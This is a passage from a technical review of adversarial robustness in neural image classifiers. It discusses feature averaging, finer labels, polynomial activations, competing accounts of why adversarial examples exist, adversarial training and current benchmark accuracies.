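The theorem requires fewer examples than features. For exact right angles, the limit is about a third of the number of features. The proof also extends to larger training sets if only a few examples lie exactly at the margin. In experiments, the same kind of change reversed almost all decisions even with far more examples than features, and making the network wider did not help.

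Fitting arbitrary labels does not show how a network will perform on new data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, therefore replaced the single examples with clusters. They proved that gradient flow then produces a network that is accurate on new inputs but still fragile, although much more robust two-layer networks exist. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that the trained network is the averaging network.

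In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this conjecture for ordinary gradient descent. Their data have the same structure as the example, with standard normal noise added to every feature. They fixed the output weights vⱼ, initialised the remaining parameters to tiny random values and trained them with the logistic loss.

The proof follows the weights step by step. After the first step, every positive neuron is active on every positive training example. Each later step then moves the weights of these neurons towards each positive example, by an amount that depends on the slope of that example's loss. The examples keep nearly equal scores throughout, so these amounts are nearly equal too. The weights of every positive neuron therefore contain nearly the same amount of each positive centre, and the same is true of the negative neurons and centres.

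The resulting network is almost perfectly accurate on unmodified inputs, but its accuracy against changes of order √(d/k) is almost zero. This result holds after a finite number of training steps, whereas that of Frei and colleagues describes the limit of infinite training. Stopping early, once the network is accurate, would therefore not obviously prevent the fragility.

With equally large classes, the attack in the proof has length 4√(d/k), which is 40 in the example rather than 10. The theorem also requires the number of features to be at least of order k¹⁰, or 10²⁰ for 100 clusters, so the example describes the idealised network and is far outside what the theorem covers. But averaging also appeared in simulations with 10 clusters and 3,072 features, well outside the theorem's range, and it persisted when the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 50,000. It also occurred when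 the angles between cluster centres differed slightly from right angles and when the centres had unequal lengths.

In the same simulations, averaging depended on a small learning rate and small starting weights, so it is unclear whether networks trained differently would be more robust. Larger starting weights may also cause problems, since other research has found that they lead to adversarial examples when the data occupy few dimensions.

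### Finer labels

The averaging network does not need to separate one positive cluster from another, because they share a label. Li and colleagues propose training on the cluster labels instead, so that the network learns to choose among k classes. To classify an input as positive or negative, the designer then subtracts the total probability of the negative clusters from that of the positive ones.

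They prove that each neuron now aligns with a single cluster centre and that the resulting two-class decision withstands changes of order √d. The network has no offsets, but the softmax function, which converts its scores to probabilities, serves the same purpose. It takes the exponential of each score, so one high score outweighs many slightly raised ones. With 50 opposing clusters, this works once the correct cluster's score exceeds the others by more than ln 50, or about 3.9.

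The proof guarantees robustness only up to √d/10, which is 10 in the example. The other proof requires 40 to defeat the averaging network, so together the proofs establish a difference only when there are more than 1,600 clusters. The idealised networks differ at much smaller sizes.

A network can classify the finer labels almost perfectly and still be fragile. Li and colleagues construct one with a neuron for each cluster, whose weights are that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Each neuron responds twice as strongly to its own cluster as to others in the class, so the network identifies clusters almost perfectly, yet it is still vulnerable to a change of order √(d/k). Gradient descent does not produce this network, because its implicit bias, which harms robustness when the labels are coarse, improves it when they are fine.

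To test the remedy on images, Li and colleagues trained ResNets from scratch to tell odd from even MNIST digits and to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. For each task, they compared a network trained on two labels with one trained on all ten. As the attacks grew, the network with ten labels was more accurate on both datasets, under both Euclidean and ∞-norm attacks. They plot these accuracies without tabulating them, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to give.

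The experiments also differ from the theory because the researchers got a two-class decision from the ten-class networks by adding and subtracting raw scores, not probabilities. In the earlier example, adding raw scores without offsets raises the length of the smallest attack only from 10 to 14. The improvement on images therefore shows that finer labels can help, but not that they help for the reason given in the theorem.

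Adversarial training also separated the clusters in the simulated data, but it gave slightly less robustness than the finer labels, even at the best training budget tried. That budget was 40, close to the most any classifier could withstand, which is half the distance between two centres.

Designers often merge labels because the final decision has only two outcomes. A company that collects malware may know whether each file steals passwords or encrypts data for ransom, but train its detector only on "malicious" and "harmless". The coarser labels are a modelling choice, like the features and the loss. Training on a separate label for each type of malware might make the detector rely on several patterns, although Li and colleagues did not test malware. Finer labels take extra work when the classes are not already known, and the theorem covers only labels that match the clusters exactly.

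### Changing the activation

Gradient flow can also find robust networks without finer labels. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) replaced the ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, which raises each neuron's positive score to a power p. (They also rescale the output to allow for the size of the neuron's weights.)

The power stops many small responses from adding up. In the example, 50 opposing neurons at 2 per cent of full output add up to 1 under the ordinary ReLU, which cancels the correct neuron. With p = 3, each contributes 0.02³, and the total is only 0.0004. More generally, suppose a network has one neuron per cluster and the attacker spreads the change over m opposing clusters. Without noise, the smallest change that reaches the boundary has length

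√(d / (1 + m^(2/p − 1)))

For p = 1 and m = 50, this length is 14. For p above 2, spreading the attack makes it longer, so the attacker should aim at a single opposing cluster. The length is then √(d/2), or about 71, which is the most any classifier can withstand.

The power also changes what the neurons learn. A neuron that starts slightly closer to one centre responds much more strongly to examples from that cluster, and these examples then pull it even closer. Each neuron therefore settles on one centre instead of an average. Min and Vidal prove that for p above 2, the trained network comes close to the best possible robustness if the clusters are tight enough.

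In experiments on simulated data with 2,000 features, 12 positive clusters and 8 negative ones, a two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons did not become robust. Neither did a four-layer network, a network with another standard activation (tanh) or a linear classifier. The polynomial network with p = 3 was nearly as robust as possible.

This result does not contradict the earlier theorems, because it concerns a different network. The proof also uses a squared loss instead of the logistic loss, and it requires noise that is small compared with the cluster centres, whereas the noise in Li and colleagues' data is about as long as the centres. It assumes that each neuron starts clearly closer to one centre than to the others. Random starting weights do not satisfy this in high dimensions, although training from them still worked in the simulations. So gradient descent on clustered data does not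 always make a network fragile, but avoiding fragility here took an activation that suits the clusters.

### The optimiser and the speed of training

The margin theorem for networks uses Euclidean length to measure parameters because gradient descent has Euclidean geometry. Faghri and colleagues showed that, in linear models, other training algorithms maximise the margin in other norms and so protect against different attackers. For a network, the effect on an attacker is less direct because the algorithm's norm measures changes to the parameters, while the attacker's measures changes to the input. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) warn in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that guarantees for gradient flow may not apply to Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, because Adam has a different implicit bias.

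Their own result concerns speed. They study a case in which the maximum-margin network is also the most robust one. The data are a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1, and the network has two ReLU neurons, one for each class:

N(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The best boundary is at zero, at distance 1 from both examples. Gradient descent moves the boundary there, but extremely slowly.

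After an initial phase, each neuron is active only on the example of its own class. The positive neuron's weight and offset then grow by equal amounts at each step, and the score s of the positive example follows

s ← s + ηe^(−s)

where η is the step size. The updates shrink as the score rises, so s grows only like ln(ηt) after t steps. The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator approaches a constant C that depends on the starting parameters, while the denominator also grows like ln(ηt). The distance of the boundary from zero is therefore about C/ln(ηt), unless the starting parameters happen to make C zero.

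Suppose C is 1 and η is 0.01. After a million steps, the boundary is at about 0.11, and after a trillion steps it is still at about 0.04. Training on spurious features is also logarithmically slow. In simulations with common choices of starting weights, convergence was often even slower than the theory predicts.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since they can contain this small network. That is plausible but unproven. Slow convergence also does limited practical harm in this example, because a boundary at 0.11 still leaves 89 per cent of the best possible margin. Linear models can converge faster with algorithms that take larger steps as the loss falls, but in a ReLU network such steps may overshoot or switch neurons off permanently. Faster convergence would not necessarily help with clustered data anyway, because the solution that training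 approaches is itself fragile.

### From clusters to photographs

Unlike raw photographs, the internal features of a trained network sometimes come close to forming neat clusters at right angles. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's features for CIFAR-10 images were much more similar within a class than between classes. When they trained a small two-layer network on these features, its neurons mixed the classes that shared a label if there were only two labels, but separated the classes if there were ten. The same happened with features from a ResNet already trained on CIFAR-10.

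These tests support the claim that averaging occurs outside simulated data, at least in a network's last layers. They do not show how much averaging contributes to the success of attacks on image classifiers, and there are competing explanations for why those attacks work. The ResNet had probably learned its clusters from the ten original labels, so a network trained on two labels from the start might have quite different features.

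In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) aim to derive formal guarantees of robustness from approximate clusters in the internal features of pretrained models. Any such guarantee has to account for the layers that produce the features, because an attacker changes pixels, and those layers may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in the features. If they do, even widely separated clusters offer little protection.

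## Are the exploitable features in the data or made by the model?

Feature averaging makes a network fragile even though the same data would allow a robust one. In the Tsipras model, by contrast, every sufficiently accurate classifier is fragile. A designer needs to know which case real images resemble more. If the data contain non-robust features that predict the label, ordinary training will keep finding them, so the designer has to restrict the features a classifier may use. If the architecture or the objective creates the weakness, the designer might be able to remove it by changing that architecture or objective, without giving up any useful feature.

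### Two altered training sets

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), argue that much of the vulnerability comes from the data. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), where the label y is 1 or −1. Its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) an attacker can reach with a change δ that stays within the budget. The weak features in the Tsipras model are useful, but their robust usefulness is negative under the attack in that model.

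Nobody can list the features of a photograph in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues separated the two kinds indirectly, by altering training sets. To make the first set, they used an adversarially trained network. For each training image, such as one of a frog, they picked another image at random and changed it in small steps until the network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to the frog. They labelled the result "frog". Anything else in the picture came from the random image, so it was uncorrelated with the label, provided that the changes carried over nothing else about the frog.

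A new network trained on this "robustified" set in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, was fairly accurate on normal test images and also resisted small attacks. When the set was built from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with larger attacks. The table gives robust accuracy when the attacker may change every pixel value by a few of its 255 levels.

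| Budget | Ordinary training | Ordinary training on the robustified set | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | 3.7% | 42.2% | – |
| 5 levels | 0.7% | 9.3% | 78.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% |

Training on the robustified set therefore helps a great deal against small attacks but hardly at all against larger ones. Ilyas and colleagues report their main results for attacks of Euclidean size 0.25, while changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an attack of Euclidean size 1.74.

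In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image, made a tiny change to the image that caused an ordinary network to predict that class, and gave the image the new label. To a person, the resulting set looks like unaltered photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

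| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New labels fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might be labelled "frog" and changed slightly towards "frog". A network that learned from the visible animal would call every dog in the test set a frog and get nothing right. Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7 per cent accuracy must come from patterns in the slight changes that also occur in real photographs of frogs.

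The random labels are weaker evidence, because a tiny change may slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a reply that Ilyas and colleagues cite, and found that it accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from this dataset were fooled more often by attacks designed for the ResNet-50. This fits the suggestion by Tsipras and colleagues that attacks transfer because different networks rely on the same non-robust features.

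### The data's geometry and the attacker's norm

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple model to explain why data would contain such features. In it, the two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ. When the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance, so a feature that varies little within a class gets a large weight even if the classes differ little on it.

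Suppose one feature has means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40 and is right 98.7 per cent of the time. The boundary is 2.2 units from the centre of each class when distance is measured in the data's standard deviations. An attacker who measures changes by Euclidean distance needs a change of only 0.125 to get from the centre to the boundary, nearly all of it in the second feature. The classifier is vulnerable because the two measures of distance don't match.

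In a slightly simplified version of the problem, adversarial training against a Euclidean attacker keeps the means but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4)

where c is zero without an attacker and positive with one. With c = 0.25, the variances become 1.46 and 0.28, and the weights 0.69 and 0.36. The attacker now needs a change of 0.93, but accuracy falls to 85 per cent. Training has in effect added uncertainty to the feature that was easy to move.

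Making a classifier robust doesn't always reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet training with standard losses produces a fragile one. The non-robust feature is in that data too, but changing the objective is enough to stop the classifier from relying on it. So we can't tell from the feature's presence in the data how much accuracy a robust classifier would lose.

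### Other ways of learning

If non-robust features are a real part of the data, other training methods might be expected to use them too. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), using three methods that do not learn from class labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. Non-robust features were much less useful under these methods than under supervised learning, while robust and natural features remained useful. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

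That conclusion is too strong as an answer to Ilyas and colleagues. A pattern can predict the class of a photograph and still be of little help in filling in its missing parts. The networks trained on relabelled images were tested on real photographs, and the patterns they had learned did predict the class. The result behind that conclusion does suggest that the objective affects whether a network picks up such patterns, which is encouraging for a designer who can change the objective.

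Li, Wang and colleagues also found that networks trained normally on robust features are still largely non-robust under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. They take this to mean that robust features alone may not be enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues have a different explanation, which depends on a way of telling whether an attack uses features of the data at all.

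### Attacks that fool only one network

Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that an attacker can design changes that fool one network but not others trained the same way. A new network trained on relabelled images with such changes learns nothing useful about real photographs. Some attacks therefore exploit an accidental quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

To detect bugs, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. They average the copies' predicted probabilities and measure how far the attack shifts this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They then divide by the typical distance between the predictions for ordinary images of the two classes. A result of 1 means that the attack shifts the average as much as replacing a real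 dog image with a real frog image typically would, and a result near 0 means that the attack barely shifts it.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks with a result below 0.10. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to minimise the loss under the worst small change to its weights, instead of to its input.

| Budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
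|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3 levels | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5 levels | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 levels | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 levels | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32 levels | – | – | 3.5% |

So against an ordinary network, most of the smallest successful attacks are bugs, while nearly all attacks at the usual budget of 8 levels use features that the copies share. The shares depend on the cut-off. At a budget of 1 level, only 23.1 per cent of attacks have a result below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds of attack.

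The bugs can still be present despite the low share at 8 levels, because a budget of 8 also permits a change of 1 level. The attack algorithm follows the slope of the loss, and with a larger budget it evidently changes shared features. A network that lost all its non-robust features could still fail because of the bugs.

A second test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training to images that had already been attacked. Ordinary attacks still produced the attacker's chosen class 95 per cent of the time. Attacks designed not to transfer did so only 4 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the images altered by these attacks went back to their original class.

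An objective that smooths the loss can remove many bugs without making the features any more robust. One such objective, sharpness-aware minimisation, raised robust accuracy at 1 level from 66.5 to 79.1 per cent and made bugs much rarer. But the average change needed to alter shared features stayed at about 3 levels, compared with 13 after adversarial training.

If bugs were responsible for the failure of the robustified set, most successful attacks on a network trained on it should be bugs. At 8 levels, only 9.6 per cent were. Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had learned non-robust features again, from images meant to contain none. When they used this network to build another robustified set, the images resembled those made with an ordinary network. They conclude that a dataset does not determine which features a network will learn, because robust features can be built out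 of non-robust ones. This is a real concession to the other side, since it means that cleaning the data may not be enough.

### Too many features for the space

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. A layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works in ordinary use because few features are active at once, so the overlaps cause little interference, which negative offsets can suppress.

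An attacker can make the interference from many features add up. If 100 directions of length 1 share 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them must be at least about 0.2. Suppose every overlap has that size and the attacker shifts every feature by 0.05, choosing each sign to raise one target. The target's own shift contributes 0.05, and the other 99 contribute 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99. The target therefore appears to rise by 1.04 instead of 0.05.

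How much superposition helps an attacker also depends on the norm. This attack has a Euclidean length of 0.5, and a change of that length applied directly to the target would raise it by 0.5. Superposition therefore gives the dense attacker about 21 times as much effect, but the Euclidean attacker only about twice as much.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, which changes how much a trained network uses superposition (storing more features than it has units). Vulnerability to Euclidean attacks generally rose with superposition but dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in non-robust networks as in robust ones.

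The evidence from real networks is less direct. There is no known way to set the amount of superposition in a ResNet, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders did better on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition because they see no other likely explanation. But Ilyas and colleagues would predict much the same result, because a network that has dropped its non-robust features has fewer features to store. Less superposition could therefore be a by-product of robustness.

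The relabelled training set is also harder for this account to explain than Gorton and Lewis suggest. They say that the tiny changes contain interfering combinations of useful features, so a network trained on them learns something useful. This would work across architectures only if different networks packed their features in similar ways. They might, because the data determine which features occur together, but then the packing would depend on the data as well as the model.

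### Too few directions in the decision

A group at the University of Iowa attributes classifiers' fragility to a different property of the model, its compression of inputs. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) proposed this explanation in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) formalized it in theorems in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, which the machine learning conference ICLR published in 2026.

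In their main example, an input is the sum of d random directions, each multiplied by 1 or −1, and the label is the sign given to the last direction. The other d − 1 signs vary freely, so a linear network has to ignore them. Its weights must therefore be at right angles to those d − 1 directions, which leaves only one line for the weights to lie along. The last direction has a length of about √d, but its component along that line is typically about 1. With 10,000 features, the network bases its decision on about a hundredth of the length of the feature that defines the label, and an attacker needs to change only that part.

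The best classifier would compare the input with every possible example and choose the nearest. It would withstand changes proportional to √d. But with 10,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible examples, so nobody could run it in this form. The theorem shows that a robust classifier is possible for these data, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build one.

Another of their theorems describes a fragile network, but the fragility comes from requiring an exact fit, which a designer could relax. The theorem concerns d random points, each with its own label, and a linear network that outputs exactly 1 for the right class and exactly 0 for all the others. With d = 10,000, a change of length about 2 is typically enough to fool this network, while the nearest-point classifier withstands changes of up to about 71. If the score for each class is instead x·xᵢ/d, where xᵢ is that class's training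 point, the wrong classes typically score about 0.01 or −0.01 rather than exactly 0. The resulting network is also linear, but it withstands changes of up to nearly 71.

Gao and colleagues report a close match between theory and experiment. In 18 linear networks with 12 input features, the average robustness was 36 per cent of the best possible, and the theory predicted 33 per cent. The test on photographs used four pairs, each matching a springer spaniel with the nearest Afghan hound. The size of the attacks was 6 to 8 per cent of half the distance between the two photographs, and the predictions ranged from 3 to 8 per cent. For one pair, the prediction was less than half the measured value. Half the distance to the nearest photograph of another breed is a generous estimate of what an ideal classifier could withstand, because unphotographed dogs may lie much closer.

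The University of Iowa (2026) presented the work as evidence that non-robust features in the training data are not the whole cause. The paper also says that the designer should not remove such features. In the main example, the network uses a non-robust component of the robust feature that defines the label, so deleting that component from the data would damage the robust feature too. On this view, the network needs to use more of the robust feature.

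Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues provide some independent support for a link between compression and fragility. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, they show that networks whose neurons or weight matrices are easy to compress can have a few highly sensitive directions that attackers can use. Their result concerns the compressibility of the network itself, though, while the Iowa theorems concern how much of the input affects the decision.

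### Class regions that fill image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that look like noise to people. To sample this region for "cat", they start from random noise and change it until the network gives "cat" a probability above 90 per cent. They estimate the region's dimension from the variances λ of the samples along their main directions:

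(Σλ)² / Σλ²

This measure of dimension is 10 if the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in others. It was about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, though another method gave about 20. For a standard network's class regions, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues call the difference exponential misalignment, since volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension. They argue that a region extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it.

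Two of their findings fit this well. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions. The few lowest-dimensional regions also produced samples that people could recognise as horses or deer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues add that forcing an image into a chosen class takes only a slightly larger change than causing any error, and that this difference shrinks as images get larger. One would expect this if every class region were close to every image.

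However, the comparison between people and networks is less fair than it looks, because the images that people would call cats also extend in all 3,072 directions. Adding any faint noise to a photograph of a cat leaves it looking like a cat. The figure of about 20 is for the photographs that people take, which are a much smaller set.

The high dimension could also be a result of fragility instead of its cause. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confidently classify noise as a cat. The samples then stay close to the noise they started from, which varies about equally in every direction, so their estimated dimension is bound to be high. Training networks specifically to reduce the dimension would be a better test, but none of the 18 networks was trained that way.

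The results weaken the hope that a new objective will be enough. CLIP, which is trained on a different objective, still had regions with a dimension above 135,000 out of 150,528. A caption of random letters gave about the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

### Telling the accounts apart

Some of these accounts are compatible because they describe different attacks. An attack that fools one network and stops working when the image is rotated slightly doesn't exploit a feature of the data. But one network's weights can't explain an attack that fools all the copies and can be used to teach a new network to recognize real frogs.

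The real conflict is about the second kind of attack. Ilyas and colleagues would remove the non-robust feature, while Gao and colleagues would keep it and make the network also use the rest of the robust feature it belongs to. Gorton and Lewis would reduce the overlap between features, which might not require removing any. The relabelled training set is not evidence for one view over the others, because all three can accept that the tiny changes contain useful information about the class.

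The test with copies doesn't settle the question either. The copies have the same architecture and training method as the attacked network, so a weakness that training always produces looks like a feature of the data. Feature averaging is an example, since the same change fools every network that averages the same clusters. A better test would compare the attacked network with copies that differ only in their starting weights, then with other architectures, and then with networks trained on other objectives. If an attack stopped working when the architecture or objective changed, that would suggest the weakness comes from the model, while an attack that worked on every network would suggest it comes from the data or from something all current networks share.

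A more decisive experiment would use computer-generated images, so the designer would know every cue that predicts the label. One training set would contain large shapes and faint patterns that both predict the label. The other would contain the same shapes, with the faint patterns assigned at random. If ordinary training on the second set gave a network that resists small attacks, the exploitable features would come from the data. If the network remained fragile, the designer could widen its layers to reduce superposition, or add pixels without adding information, and see which change affects the size of the smallest successful attack. The robustified set was an attempt at the first half of this experiment, but it relied on a trained network to decide which features to keep.

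## How much does training against the attacker repair, and at what cost?

Adversarial training changes the objective so that using non-robust features no longer lowers the loss. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst permitted change to each example. No such formula exists for a neural network, so training has to search for a harmful change before every update.

### What the network learns in each round

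Each round of training first holds the weights w fixed and alters the inputs, then holds the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the weights:

x̃ = x + clip(η̃ × slope of the attacker's objective at x)

w ← w − η × slope of the loss at x̃

The clip keeps the change within the attacker's budget, and η̃ and η are step sizes. Practical versions usually take several small attack steps. With ten steps, each update requires roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

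Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, follow the weights of a two-layer network through this process, with one attack step per round. Their artificial images are made of patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like a cat's ears, and the others contain a faint, non-robust one, like fur texture that blends into the background. In their simulation, one patch of 16 has the robust feature at strength 2, and the other 15 have the non-robust feature at strength 1. The attacker can change each value by up to 1.2, which is enough to erase the non-robust feature but not the robust one.

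Either feature is enough to classify unmodified images, but ordinary training mostly learns the non-robust one. Early in training, the network's response to a patch grows with the cube of the match between patch and weights. The weight on a feature therefore grows in proportion to the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature and 2³ = 8 for the robust one. Growth also increases with the square of the current weight, so the gap between the two weights widens. Once the network fits the training data, the loss is nearly flat, so the weight on the robust feature stays smaller.

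Adversarial training starts the same way, because a network with tiny weights gives the attack step almost no slope to follow. Once the weight on the non-robust feature is large enough, the attack reaches full strength and erases that feature from every patch, so its weight stops growing. The robust feature still has a strength of 0.8 after the attack, and its weight keeps growing, but only in proportion to 0.8³, or about 0.5. In the simulation, this change came after about 150 of 1,000 rounds. Until then, the network had perfect standard accuracy and no robust accuracy, so a designer who watched only standard accuracy would have stopped too early.

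Li and Li's claim that the final network withstands every permitted change seems too strong. The attack in their training procedure only weakens the features of the true class, but an attacker could also add features of another class. In the simulation, the budget allows the other class's robust feature to appear at strength 1.2 in all 16 patches. A network that adds up its responses to that feature would then score the wrong class far higher than the right one, which has a single patch at 0.8. The same problem arises under the theorem's general assumptions, because they require far more faint patches than strong ones. The analysis explains how learning shifts from one feature to the other, but its guarantee seems to hold only against attacks that weaken the true class's features.

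They also tested real images, using the method of Ilyas and colleagues to make versions that keep mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, networks with ordinary training mostly learned the non-robust versions, while adversarially trained networks learned more from the robust ones. The test partly guarantees this result, because an adversarially trained network produced the robust versions.

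### Current robust accuracies

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table gives its figures from early April 2026 for attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
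|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second place | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100, first place | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reports that it was still in first place. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (July 2026) took from the leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024, so published progress on this benchmark seems to have slowed.

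Adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust. Crawford and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of only 0.7 per cent for an ordinary network against the same attack. But an attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify more than a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right, and the best CIFAR-100 model more than two fifths.

These figures are also upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. The second-place model adds an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. It scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a further attack reduced its score to 73.10 per cent.

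How much standard accuracy a robust model loses depends on which model it is compared with. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100 per cent, so their robust model falls around 6 points short. It is less than 2 points below the ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues trained, which reached 95.3 per cent. *VanillaBench* therefore looks up the standard accuracy of each robust model's own architecture as well as the best results of any model.

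Training against the attacker also takes a lot of data and computing. The leading model used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real image in the CIFAR-10 training set. Testing takes so much computing that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used only a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of 100, which raised the measured accuracies by about half a point.

### Is the lost accuracy unavoidable?

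In the Tsipras model, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust once the attacker can reverse the weak features. In Li and Li's model, the robust feature alone identifies the class, so a classifier can ignore the other feature without losing standard accuracy. Which model describes photographs better depends partly on how close together images of different classes lie.

Li and Li cite a finding by Yang and colleagues (2020) that the usual attack budgets are much smaller than the distance between images of different classes. If any two images with different labels are more than twice the budget apart, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest image gets all of them right, even under attack, because an altered image is still closer to its original than to any image of another class. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict for such a collection of images.

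The separation of image datasets shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the images collected so far, but not that one exists for new images or that training can find it. A sample from the Tsipras model would be separated too. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, even the closest two examples with different labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.16. Yet the theorem still limits the accuracy of any classifier on new examples from that model. In high dimension, a finite sample can be widely separated even when the distributions behind it are not.

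The leaderboard gives some evidence that part of the standard accuracy lost by training against the attacker is avoidable. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 model with 91.10 per cent standard accuracy and 65.87 per cent robust accuracy. The current leader is 2.6 points higher on standard accuracy and 7.8 points higher on robust accuracy. Since both figures improved, the 2020 model had not reached a strict limit on the trade-off between them. The newer model is larger and had far more training images, so some of the earlier loss probably came from too little data or too small a network, though this doesn't show that the loss can be eliminated. Bartoldson and colleagues study how robustness depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images.

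### When the two steps never settle

Alternating between attack and training can fail. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove this for a linear soft-margin SVM in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Their features are independent within each class, and each feature's means in the two classes have equal size and opposite sign. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker's budget is at least the size of its mean. In each round, the attacker makes the change that is worst for the current weights, and the designer fits a new SVM to the altered data.

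In the Tsipras model, an SVM retrained on each attack fits that attack but fails against the next one. The weak features have a mean of 0.04y, and the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.08. If the SVM gives these features positive weights, the attacker subtracts 0.08y and the mean becomes −0.04y. An SVM trained on the shifted data gives them negative weights. The best attack then adds 0.08y to the original features, so the mean becomes 0.12y and the next SVM gives them positive weights again.

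Balcan and colleagues prove that if a non-robust feature has a positive weight in one round of training, its weight is never positive in the next, and likewise for negative weights. With enough non-robust features and a suitable regularisation constant, the SVM also always keeps a substantial share of its weight on these features, so the weights can't settle by shrinking to zero and training never converges.

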